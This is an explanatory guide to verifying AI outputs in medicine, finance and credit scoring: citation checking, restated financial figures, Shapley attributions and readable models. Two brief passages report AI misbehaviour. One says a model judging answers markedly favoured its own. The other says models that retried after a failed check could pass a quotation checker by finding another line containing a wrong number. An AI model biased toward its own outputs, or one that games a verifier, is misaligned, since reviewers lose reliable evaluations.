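Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the developers' account of an earlier version of the study, describes some of the errors. GPT-4 with retrieval recommended 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. Another answer included the claim that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but the finding in the cited source was the opposite. Both sources were real and on the right topic, so checking for broken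 links would not have exposed either error.

VeriFact (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does the same kind of checking against a patient's own record. It splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it fetches up to 50 relevant facts from the notes, and a language model labels the statement "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "not addressed". In one summary, VeriFact rejected the claim that a patient was intubated for worsening septic shock, because the nursing notes showed that staff had intubated him for a procedure.

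To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from hospital summaries of 100 patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. The table shows the results for summaries written by a language model.

| Unit checked | VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians' consensus | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
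| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact does this task better than the average clinician. But their comparison favors the software, because it measures VeriFact against a consensus and clinicians against each other, and a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one clinician's answers. Suppose each clinician matches the consensus on 94 percent of claims and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians would then agree only about 89 percent of the time, even though each matched the consensus more often than VeriFact did. SourceCheckup's developers made a similar comparison when they reported that their judge agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than physicians agreed with each other.

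VeriFact's verdicts also depend on what the search finds. In one configuration, retrieving 50 facts instead of 5 increased agreement on single claims from 70.9 to 88.8 percent. The order and format of the facts can also change the verdict. According to one patient's summary, taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone had led to his altered mental state. When VeriFact listed the facts by relevance, its verdict was "not supported", because doctors had attributed his condition to infection. When it listed the same seven facts by date, the verdict was "supported", although the nursing note recorded only that he had taken the wrong drug, not that this had affected his mental state.

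A clinician can therefore take a second model's "not supported" label as a reason to open the source, but should still check important statements labeled "supported." VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, so it can confirm an error that someone copied from an old note.

### Results from current assistants

VeriFact and SourceCheckup tested models that are now old. The most recent large test covers a consumer product, the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and used a checking model to compare the statements in the overviews with the cited pages. They estimate that the cited page supported 56.7 percent of the cited statements they could score. Of all statements, 20.8 percent were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked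 whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

The 56.7 percent estimate corrects for the checking model's mistakes. The model agreed with human reviewers on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements it rejected a statement that the reviewers considered supported. The researchers also found no relation between how well the sources supported an overview's statements and the overview's medical accuracy. A statement can be true even if the linked page doesn't support it, and an outdated page can support a false statement.

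There is less direct evidence on the assistants that doctors use. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence did best on all five criteria, including verifiability. Its largest lead was on source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points.

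These preferences do not show how often a cited source supports a statement. In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without their citations. The median comparison took 127 seconds, too short to open many sources. Physicians agreed on verifiability only slightly more than chance. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the survey, although the comparisons were blinded.

Feng and colleagues also had the three general-purpose models judge the answers, and GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own. A hospital buying a summary tool with automatic checking should therefore ask whether the same model writes and checks the summaries, as in VeriFact. It should also ask for the results of a human check of whether the patient record supports the summaries, because many developers may not have done one. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented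 Large Language Models* covered 157 healthcare studies, of which 116 reported no check of whether the evidence supported the output.

### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall and citation precision measure the quality of a system's links. Recall is the share of statements that their links support, and precision is the share of links that support the statement they accompany. *MedCite* (2025), a system for adding citations to medical answers, uses both.

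Suppose a page has 20 statements that need a source. Eighteen have one link each and two have none. A clinician opens the 18 links and finds that 15 support their statements.

- Citation recall = 15 / 20 = 75 percent
- Citation precision = 15 / 18 = 83 percent

A vendor can improve precision by removing links. If the software kept only its ten highest-confidence links, and all ten were good, precision would rise to 100 percent but recall would fall to 50 percent. A hospital should therefore ask for both numbers. When a statement has several links, one good link is enough for recall, but each useless link still lowers precision.

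A clinician can calculate these figures without code by reading a page, noting whether each statement has a link, opening the links and counting the results. When a hospital wants to judge the whole system, the choice of pages matters because a few easy cases could make the system look better than it is. Neither measure accounts for severity, so a wrong visit date counts as much as a tenfold dose error, and neither counts facts missing from the page.

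### Whether a summary with references speeds up chart review

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested summaries for patients much like the woman in the invented case. Their software used GPT-4o to extract items such as ejection fraction and past heart procedures from selected notes, keeping the type and date of each note. GPT-4o then combined the items into a summary that ended with a list of source notes.

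Eight physicians each reviewed the records of the same eight patients with heart failure and answered 19 questions about each patient. They alternated between using the record alone and using the record with a summary. They averaged 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it. The 51-second difference was not statistically significant, and a group of eight is too small to rule out either a useful time saving or no saving at all. Accuracy was also similar, at 86.7 percent with the summary and 88.1 percent without it.

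The physicians' opinions of the summaries were more positive than these results. All eight said they were likely or very likely to use the summaries in practice, and seven said the summaries would save time. Physicians who relied on the summary for more of their answers did finish faster, though they may have relied on it more in simple cases.

When they had a summary, physicians answered 69.5 percent of the questions without opening the record. They valued the references, but the list named only the note and was at the bottom of the page. Some asked for references that appear when they point at a statement, to avoid scrolling down each time. Verma and colleagues did not measure whether the references helped anyone catch an error.

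### Which statements to open first

If it takes 45 seconds to open a source and read around the highlighted line, the physician can check six statements in four and a half minutes, nearly half her time. She should check the statements that would change the treatment if they were wrong, including those that match her expectations, since she is least likely to question them.

Doctors don't always check a statement against its source. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, one Dutch physician described relying on personal judgement: "It looks right. I can use this one." This approach catches strange statements, but an ejection fraction of 35 percent looks right for a patient with heart failure even if her record gives a different figure. Others checked whether the cited source was reliable, but a reliable source may not support the statement.

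Among the statements that matter to the decision, some kinds deserve priority:

- exact values, such as doses, test results and dates;
- reasons, often marked by "because" or "due to", since a model can join two events that the record only lists;
- negative statements, such as "no history of kidney disease";
- changes, such as starting or stopping a drug, which a later note may have reversed;
- statements with no link, or with a label such as "unverified".

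The physician would start with the ejection fraction, because it affects which drugs suit the patient. She would then open the source for spironolactone, which records what changed, when and why, and check the guideline's recommendation on SGLT2 inhibitors and its exceptions. She could check statements about an old wrist fracture later.

### What to look for in the source

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A working link shows only that the source exists. To answer the other two questions, the physician has to read the original passage and the lines around it, not the model's paraphrase.

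| Type of statement | What to look for | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Patient, date, unit, and any newer result | The 35 percent comes from a scan four years ago |
| Change to a drug | Whether it happened or someone only proposed it, and what later notes contain | The letter says "consider stopping spironolactone" |
| Reason | Whether the author of the note gives that reason | The potassium result dates from after she stopped the drug |
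| Absence of a condition | Whether someone asked or tested for it | The note simply doesn't mention kidney disease |
| Guideline recommendation | Current version, patients covered, exceptions | The recommendation excludes patients with very poor kidney function |
| Study result | Patients, comparison, outcome and size of effect | The trial enrolled few people over 70 |

Several notes may show the same test result only because it was copied from one entry, so the physician should trace it back to the original report.

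When a statement cites a study, she should also compare the strength of its wording with the study's. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* examined two models' draft updates to a lymphoma guideline. Both tended to overstate evidence, for example by calling modest effects "practice-changing". One, a GPT model, also took the wrong data from a study 15 times and invented 12 studies. The abstract may be enough to reveal an exaggeration, but she may need the results section or a table to find a wrong figure.

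It helps to record more than whether the source supports the statement. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* recommends six judgements: directly supported, supported with qualification, extrapolatory (the claim goes beyond the evidence), contradicted, not addressed, and source unavailable. A source that won't open leaves the statement unchecked but doesn't prove that the model invented it.

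When a source does not support a statement, the hospital needs to know why before it can ask the vendor for a fix. Reviewers in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) could see the documents a system had cited and those it had retrieved but not cited. They called a problem a reasoning failure if the system had found the right document but ignored or misread it, a retrieval failure if the search had missed the right document in the record, and a true knowledge gap if the record never contained the information. No change to the software could fix a true knowledge gap. A physician doesn't have time for this analysis during a visit, but she can save the page and report the statement for someone else to investigate.

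### Looking for omissions

Checking links cannot reveal a fact that the summary left out, because every link starts from a statement in the summary. An omission can be as dangerous as an error. If the woman once had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that SGLT2 inhibitors can trigger, the page could omit it and still have 100 percent citation recall and precision. VeriFact would not detect the omission either, because it checks only the statements in the text. When Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade Google's overviews against criteria written by physicians, the overviews earned 54.2 percent of the points for accuracy but only 21.6 percent for completeness.

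To find omissions, the physician needs a list that does not come from the summary. She should write it before reading the page, or use one that the hospital's cardiologists have prepared, so that the summary does not shape her idea of what matters. For an SGLT2 inhibitor, the list might include:

- the latest ejection fraction and its date;
- recent kidney function, potassium and blood pressure;
- current drugs, including any that other clinics prescribe;
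- allergies and earlier reactions to drugs;
- the type of diabetes, if any, and any past ketoacidosis;
- hospital admissions in the past year.

She then looks for each item on the page. If one is missing, she checks the part of the record that would hold it, such as the laboratory results, drug list or allergy list. Or she searches the notes for a word such as "ketoacidosis" and its abbreviation, "DKA". She should also compare the date of the newest note in the record with the date of the summary's newest source. If the record contains a discharge letter from last week but the summary's newest source is from May, she should read the letter.

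The software can also omit facts because it doesn't read the records that contain them. Verma and colleagues limited their summaries to a few types of recent note, leaving out emergency department notes, documents from other hospitals, and laboratory results not mentioned in a note. Their software could therefore miss yesterday's potassium result even if GPT-4o made no mistakes. The physician can use the vendor's list of the record types the software reads to see which others she has to check herself every time.

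The physicians in that study were already cautious about missing information. They relied on the summary alone for 82.7 percent of answers about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6 percent of answers about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, another class of heart drug. The second kind of question often requires confirming that the patient never had a problem, and its absence from the summary is weak evidence of that.

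Cited studies need a similar check. A statement may accurately report that a drug reduced hospital admissions but leave out its side effects or the patients the trial excluded. The physician can look for these in the study's results, eligibility criteria and limitations, even if the link leads only to the sentence about the benefit.

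## Checking a figure in a financial analysis

Suppose an analyst is reviewing an investment note drafted by an AI system. One sentence gives a company's revenue growth in 2025 as 9.5 percent, with two source links. One link opens the 2025 annual report at revenue of $451 million, and the other opens the 2024 report at $412 million. The arithmetic is correct:

(451 − 412) / 412 = 9.5 percent

But the company later restated its 2024 revenue to $405 million, and the 2025 report prints that number beside the 451. Growth was really

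(451 − 405) / 405 = 11.4 percent

The company published both numbers the system used, so someone who opened the links and redid the calculation would approve a wrong figure.

### What a number needs besides a link

To interpret a number in a filing, the analyst needs to know its cell in the table, its unit, the period it covers, the version of the accounts it belongs to and, if someone calculated it, the formula.

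In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) use the term "right number, wrong account" for a number that is copied correctly but given the wrong meaning. They asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

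### From the filing to the sentence

Errors can start in the filing itself. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026), a paper from the company Kepler AI on following a line of the accounts from year to year, reports that Palantir filed three years of cash-flow numbers under the wrong machine-readable labels in its 2021 annual report. An internal figure can also be wrong because of a mistake in the company's ledger.

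The software then has to find the right table. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that looked up Walmart's total income before tax when it needed income from continuing operations. The agent reported that income outside the United States had fallen 8.9 percent, when it had risen 65.6 percent.

A model can find the right table but read the wrong cell. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked a model for a Bank of America item for the first nine months of 2025. The model quoted the correct line, which contains four numbers, but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145, which was in another column.

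The formula may use the wrong inputs. One of the agents in Guan and colleagues' data calculated a Caterpillar segment's share of revenue as 19.1 percent by dividing by total company revenue. It should have divided by the revenue of all reportable segments, which it had already retrieved, to get 17.5 percent.

Finally, the written description of a correct result can be wrong. Another agent calculated a change in Citibank's pension expense as −27 + 21 = −6, then described it as a $6 million increase.

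Guan and colleagues had a language model sort 190 wrong answers by the earliest error in each. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence accounted for 145 of them (76 percent), and a wrong definition, method or interpretation for 32 (17 percent). Only two were accounting errors such as bad arithmetic or a wrong sign. No person checked the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to suggest that redoing the arithmetic would catch few errors.

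### Links to table cells

For a table, a source link to the page or even the line is too coarse. *TraceBack* (2026) defines the target as the smallest set of cells sufficient to derive the answer, including cells whose values don't appear in the answer. The link for the sentence about growth should therefore highlight the cells containing 451 and 412, since growth is calculated from them, even though the sentence contains neither number.

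An analyst can use such a link without help, but has to read the column heading and the unit, which may be somewhere else, as well as the highlighted number. For example, large investment managers report their holdings on Form 13F, where values are in thousands of dollars in filings made before 3 January 2023 and in whole dollars in filings made since. An analyst who overlooks the change will be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

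Software that checks evidence can miss these details too. Nandula tested ten language models, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, on 1,000 questions about filings by 45 large US companies. Each model received three pages and had to return a number, its page and an exact quotation. A program then checked whether the quotation was on the page and contained the number.

On its first attempt, the best model gave a correct answer with valid evidence for 82.7 percent of the answerable questions. But across the ten models, 944 wrong answers passed every check. Of these, 57 percent had the wrong scale or unit, and 30 percent came from the right line but the wrong period or column.

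Nandula also let models try again after a failed check. Retrying raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it significantly increased that number. A model can pass the check by finding another line that contains its wrong number. The paper is not peer-reviewed, and an AI assistant did the quality control on the questions, but this weakness follows from how the checker works. A bank should therefore ask what a vendor's "verified" label covers, particularly whether the software checks the column and the unit.

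### XBRL tags in company filings

US public companies file their financial statements with tags in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which lets software read what each number measures. Apple's 2021 annual report, for example, prints "880" in its cash flow statement. As Martin shows, the tags identify this as:

- proceeds from issuing common stock;
- for Apple;
- from 29 September 2019 to 26 September 2020;
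- in US dollars, rounded to the nearest million.

An analyst can see these details without code by clicking on a tagged number in the viewer on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) website. Checking them would have exposed the Bank of America error, because the tag on −2,874 gives a different period from the one in the question.

Mistakes are still possible with tags, partly because many concepts are similar. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 reported Exxon Mobil's long-term debt due within a year (4,892) as its current debt (4,955). Software can also pick the wrong tagged number. *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025) describes a model that was meant to find Coca-Cola's 2023 net income but chose an entry from the statement of shareholders' equity. Some data has no tags, including the tables of executives' deferred pay that Zhu and colleagues used.

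XBRL is of limited help with the restated revenue because the 412 and the 405 would normally have the same tag, company, year and unit. They differ only in the filing they come from.

### Restated and reclassified years

An annual report usually shows three years of income and cash flows, so most years appear in three successive reports. The figures for a given year may differ between reports because the company corrected an error or moved items from one line to another.

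Tesla's 2015 report gives automotive revenue of $3,741.0 million. In the 2016 report, the line with the same tag shows $3,431.6 million for 2015, because Tesla had moved $309.4 million of leasing revenue to a separate line. Total automotive revenue in 2016, including leasing, was $6,350.8 million. That is 70 percent growth from $3,741.0 million, but it would seem to be 85 percent if compared with the $3,431.6 million that excludes leasing.

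Companies often rearrange the lines in their financial statements from one year to the next. Martin's software compared consecutive annual reports from 200 randomly chosen companies, one financial statement at a time. In 17 percent of the comparisons, it found that the company had split, combined or otherwise rearranged lines, and 194 of the 200 companies had done so at least once. The software had to infer these changes because filings contain no machine-readable record of which old line became which new one. Accounting rules require only a note in words, which an analyst can find by searching the filing for "reclassified", "restated" or "recast".

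### Calculations written out as formulas

When a language model calculates growth internally, the analyst sees only "9.5 percent". A safer design has the model choose the inputs and the formula, and leaves the calculation to a spreadsheet or other program. The result might look like this:

| Cell | Item | Value ($ million) | Period | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Revenue | 451 | 2025 | 2025 annual report |
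| C3 | Revenue | 412 | 2024 | 2024 annual report |
| C4 | Growth | =(C2-C3)/C3 | | |

Most analysts can read this sheet unaided, though many would need help with the same calculation in Python. The problem is visible in the last column, where the two inputs come from different reports even though the 2025 report shows both years. Recalculating the sheet would not catch this, because it would produce 9.5 percent again.

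C4 has to contain a live formula, because if it contains a typed "9.5%", the spreadsheet is no easier to check than the sentence. The filing column is also only as reliable as the system that filled it in, so for an important figure the analyst can compare the column with the action log, which records the files the system opened.

### Data lineage inside banks

Many of the numbers a bank uses never appear in a public filing. To trace them, the bank needs a record of where its data came from, which banks call data lineage. The lineage record for the income on the loan officer's screen could show that the bank got a monthly salary from a payroll service and multiplied it by 12.

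BCBS 239 is the international standard for risk data. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published it in January 2013, after the financial crisis, and banks had three years to comply. It has 14 principles, 11 for the largest banks and three for their supervisors (Kutler, 2026, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*).

Finextra's *Banks still lagging in meeting risk data aggregation and reporting principles* describes a Basel Committee progress report on 31 global banks, seven years after the deadline for complying with the principles. Walker and Erlandsson's *Focusing your BCBS 239 effort* reports that only two banks complied fully. In January 2026, the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* still listed lineage, the record of the data's route, among the difficult parts, because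 banks have old systems, keep data in many places and have to update the record whenever the route changes.

An analyst may be unable to trace a figure all the way to its source. The lineage record, if there is one, is often a diagram of systems and transfers, which she can probably follow if the labels are in business language. The rules that change the data at each step may be in code, and she would have to ask the staff responsible for the data about them. The BCBS 239 principles cover risk data, so a bank that follows them may have no lineage record for a sales figure, although some banks have extended them to other data.

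### How current models score

FinanceBench, released in 2023, was an early test of whether models could answer questions about SEC filings. According to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026), it contains more than 10,000 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo had mixed results on it. Many such tests scored only the answer, and *Fin-RATE* (2026) points out that this can't show whether a model misread the document, confused two periods or reasoned badly. Several newer benchmarks also score the evidence or the reasoning steps.

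Zhu and colleagues wrote 540 questions on financial statements, investment managers' holdings and executives' deferred pay. They scored each number in an agent's report three times. The table gives the percentage of scored numbers that passed.

| Agent | Digits and arithmetic match the source | Number has the right meaning | Cited source supports both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
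| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8 | 94.7 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2 | 84.6 | 78.1 |

Copying errors have become rare, so checking only that a number appears in the source will miss most of the remaining mistakes. Results were much worse for the combined holdings of investment groups such as Point72, although these questions covered only nine groups. About 91 percent of those numbers matched a source, but fewer than half had the right meaning.

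The scoring program also needed checking. On the same reports, it passed 70.8 percent of Claude's numbers on meaning before Zhu and colleagues fixed its faults, and 93.8 percent afterwards. A buyer who sees a high evidence score should ask whether people have checked the scoring program.

Longer analyses are harder. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) contains 928 research questions written by 52 finance professionals, with points for each step, such as choosing the right fiscal year or adjusting an earnings figure. The best of ten AI agents earned 58.8 percent of the points. The writers chose questions that existing systems failed, so this score does not estimate performance on routine work.

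Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) mainly scores the content of answers and gives no credit if an essential fact is wrong. In its table of 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.4 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.5 percent. The highest score in any category was 84.8 percent, for earnings analysis, but no model exceeded 34.5 percent on financial modelling. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the test.

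*FORCE-Bench* (2026) checks agents' answers about a company's financial obligations against the company's own accounting system. A purpose-built finance agent scored 0.77 for accuracy, while GPT 5.5, a general model run on a low reasoning setting, scored 0.67. The test treats the accounting system as correct, so an agent that repeats a bookkeeping error is marked correct.

Automatic checking works best when software can compare an answer with tagged data. On questions about subtotals in financial statements, Guan and colleagues' checker accepted only one of 96 wrong answers. It did much worse on 357 multi-step analyses, where it accepted 90 answers, 21 of them wrong, and rejected 65 correct ones. An analyst could use it to decide which answers to review first, but its approval is weak evidence that a complex analysis is correct.

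### An order of checks for the analyst

It is natural to open the links first and then redo the arithmetic, but in the restated-revenue example that would only confirm the wrong answer. The analyst should settle which numbers belong in the calculation before she checks how the system used them:

1. **Claim.** Write down what the figure should measure: the company or group, the item, the period, the unit and the comparison. "Revenue growth" might mean total growth or growth without acquisitions.
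2. **Version.** Find the latest filing that shows all the years in the comparison, including any amended filing, and search it for notes on restated or reclassified amounts.
3. **Cells.** In that filing, read the row, column heading and unit for each input.
4. **Formula.** Check that it uses those inputs and the right definition, especially the denominator.
5. **Arithmetic.** Recalculate the result.
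6. **Sentence.** Compare the wording with the result, including words such as "increase" or "majority".

In the example, the second step replaces 412 with 405, and the fifth gives 11.4 percent. If she had started with the arithmetic, she would have had to redo it.

An earlier version of a figure is sometimes the right one to use. To judge whether a forecast of 2024 revenue was accurate when the company first reported its results, she may need the original 412, because the forecaster could not have known about a later change in presentation. The note should then state that it uses revenue as first reported.

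Long series have another problem, because companies restate only the few years shown in the new report. In Apple's cash flow statements, the financing line called "Other" was −$105 million for 2019. The 2022 report gives $754 million for 2020 because Apple had moved the $880 million from issuing stock into that line. On the old basis, the 2020 figure was −$126 million. Apple never restated 2019 on the new basis, so the analyst should either start the series in 2020 or mark the break on the chart.

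## Checking why a credit or clinical risk score came out as it did

Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 14 percent chance of default. The loan officer can't look that figure up in a filing or bank statement, but he can check the data the model used to calculate it. If the application lists $900 of monthly debt payments and the model received $9,000, the bank can correct the value and run the model again. If the inputs are right, he needs to know how much each one contributed to the result.

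### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs, such as income or blood pressure. The usual method for data in rows and columns is the Shapley value, which is also the basis of the SHAP charts that the data scientists in Kaur's study misread.

Suppose a bank uses a credit score in which higher is better, and approves anyone with 30 or more. It compares a declined applicant, who has high debt and a missed payment, with an approved reference applicant who has neither. The bank runs four records through the model:

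| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| Low debt, no missed payment (reference applicant) | 50 |
| High debt, no missed payment | 40 |
| Low debt, missed payment | 35 |
| High debt, missed payment (declined applicant) | 15 |

The declined applicant scores 35 points below the reference. If the bank switches the debt first, the score falls by 10 points (from 50 to 40). If it switches the debt after the missed payment, the score falls by 20 (from 35 to 15). The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, so debt's value is −15. Switching the missed payment lowers the score by 15 points if done first and 25 if done second, so its value is −20. Together, the two values account for the full 35-point difference.

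On their own, the two problems take only 10 and 15 points off the score. The remaining 10 points come off when an applicant has both, and the Shapley method attributes half of them to each problem.

With n inputs, the Shapley value of input k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the score of a record that has the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference's values for the rest, so the second bracket is the change in score when input k is also switched to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. With two inputs, each share is 1/2, which gives the simple averages above.

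The number of records doubles with each added input, from 4 for two inputs to 64 for six and more than a million for twenty. Software therefore often approximates the values or treats related inputs as one group.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method for declined loans at the US bank Wells Fargo. It compares the applicant with one chosen reference, as in the example, whereas SHAP averages over many records.

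They also recommend calculating the contributions in log odds, which explains some of the strange numbers on these charts. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. For the loan officer's applicant they are 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163, and at the bank's limit of 10 percent they are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. The first number is 1.47 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 1.47 is 0.38. A contribution of 0.38 would therefore raise an applicant's probability of default from 10 to 14 percent, an increase of 4 percentage points rather than 38.

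### How the comparison changes the reasons

In the example, the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal. If the bank instead uses a reference applicant who was approved with a missed payment, low debt and a score of 35, both applicants have missed a payment, so that input receives 0 and debt receives −20. Debt is now the main reason, even though the model and the declined applicant are the same as before.

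The reasons given for a clinical score also depend on whom the software compares the patient with. If it compares a 74-year-old woman with the average adult, her age will probably be the main reason given for her high risk, but if it compares her with other women in their seventies, age will contribute almost nothing and her kidney function may come first. A physician deciding on treatment will usually learn more from the comparison with women of similar age.

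Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how much the choice of comparison group matters. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo method.) They compared each declined applicant with applicants who had only just passed, once using 50 drawn at random and once using the 50 whose records the model treated as most similar. The leading reason for the decline differed for 32 percent of declined applicants.

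Because the data were simulated, the researchers could also replace the model with the true formula for default risk. The leading reason stayed the same for 93 percent of applicants, so in this test the choice of comparison group affected the reasons more than the model's errors did.

The table shows one of their applicants, whom they chose because the shift was unusually large. Contributions are in log odds, and positive numbers count against the applicant.

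| | Declined applicant | Random applicants who just passed | Similar applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 53% | 53% on average | 27% on average |
| Any account 30 or more days late | Yes | 54% of them | All of them |
| Contribution of late payments | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit, such as credit cards | | −0.07 | 1.14 |

The reason for the refusal depends on the comparison group, even though the arithmetic is correct each time. It is late payments when the applicant is compared with the random group, and heavy use of credit when the applicant is compared with people who had also paid late but were approved.

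The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet when he was compared with the random group, the age of his credit file counted against him by 0.40. A loan officer would be right to question that. Here, the simulation's designers had made older files riskier for people who use much of their credit, but at a real bank the same result could indicate faulty data.

An auditor should find out which reference group the bank uses and whether the bank chose it before seeing the case. For a disputed refusal, the auditor can also ask for each input's contribution to the score to be recalculated against another reasonable reference group. If the leading reason changes, the bank should be able to defend its choice of group.

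### What would have to change for approval

A counterfactual is a changed version of a case, used to see whether and how the output changes. Applicants often want one that ends in approval. With low debt, the applicant in the first example would score 35, and without the missed payment he would score 40. Both scores are past the bank's limit of 30, so both counterfactuals are correct answers. If the software displays only one, the user should know what rule was used to select it.

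The applicant can reduce his debt but cannot undo a payment he missed last year, so advice to have no missed payments is useless to him unless the entry is a mistake. In that case it is the most useful thing the bank could tell him, because he can dispute the entry.

Software often looks for the smallest change to an application that would lead to approval. Nair and colleagues see several problems with this. The bank estimates the boundary between approval and refusal from data, so an applicant who just crosses it may still be refused after the next update. Each applicant also gets a different reference point, which is hard to explain to customers. Some facts are easier to change than others, so Nair and colleagues suggest searching only among those an applicant can influence.

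Other suggestions have parts that can't all be true at once. A program might advise an applicant to use 20 percent of his credit limit while leaving him with a $5,000 balance on a $10,000 limit, which would mean using 50 percent.

In medicine, a counterfactual can be dangerous if someone reads it as treatment advice. Suppose a model assigns a higher risk score to patients who take a certain heart drug, because doctors prescribe it to the sickest. Deleting the drug from the record would lower the score, but stopping the drug could harm the patient. The counterfactual shows only how the score would change if the record were different, so it isn't evidence of what would happen to the patient.

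A domain expert can run simple counterfactual tests without writing code if the vendor provides a test screen. She copies the case, changes one input to another realistic value, and compares the scores. She should also try changing two inputs together, since single changes can miss effects that depend on both.

### Models that people can read directly

Some models need little explanation because people can inspect all their parts, as with the additive model in Kaur and colleagues' test. Such a model has the form

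f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where b is a starting value and each g is a curve or a set of points for one input. To find what debt contributed, the bank subtracts the reference applicant's value on the debt curve from the declined applicant's value. The order of the inputs makes no difference, although the choice of reference still does.

The best-known argument for such models comes from a 2015 medical study by Rich Caruana and colleagues. They trained an additive model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Patients with asthma had in fact died less often in the data, because hospitals had often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment helped them survive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged people who needed that treatment.

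The model had a separate term for asthma, so doctors could see the flaw and the developers could remove or change the term. An earlier team had found the same pattern in the 1990s with a different readable method. The team decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients, partly because nobody could tell what similar errors the network contained.

Attribution might also have exposed the asthma problem in a neural network, but only if someone had examined patients with asthma and noticed that the condition was lowering their scores. In the additive model, anyone who read through the terms could see the effect.

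Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use readable models rather than opaque models with separate explanations. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be a copy of the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argued that readable models need not be less accurate on structured data, which has meaningful columns such as income or age. The two kinds of model were almost equally accurate in the census test by Kaur and colleagues, which fits her view.

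The argument for complex models is that the meaning of one fact can depend on others. In the first example, an additive model that matched the three higher scores would give the declined applicant 50 − 10 − 15 = 25, while the original model gives 15. If people with both problems default more often than a score of 25 implies, the additive model underestimates their risk. Sudjianto and Burakov favour boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, because these models let the effect of heavy credit use vary with payment history.

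Developers can capture some of these combinations by adding terms for pairs of inputs to an additive model. But Nair and colleagues show that once two inputs interact, even in a simple formula, the bank again has to decide how to divide their joint effect. The model then loses part of its advantage.

A bank can settle much of this dispute for its own loans by testing both kinds of model on the same past applications. If the readable model is about as accurate, it is the better choice because staff can check it before it affects anyone. Staff still have to examine it critically, since most of Kaur's participants missed the problem behind the jump at age 38.

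### Inputs that overlap

Credit and medical records often contain the same information several times. If two inputs record the same missed payment, the Shapley method may divide its effect between them. In the first example, the missed payment's −20 could be split into two contributions of −10. Debt, at −15, would then become the largest single contribution only because the bank had recorded the missed payment twice.

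Removing one input at a time gives an even more misleading result. Sudjianto and Burakov show that if you remove either of two duplicate inputs, the other still supplies all the information, so both seem worthless.

Overlap also leads software to score impossible records. To calculate Shapley values, the software mixes the applicant's values with those of the reference. It might combine the applicant's balance and credit limit with the reference's percentage of credit in use. The model wasn't trained on records like this, so its score may be meaningless.

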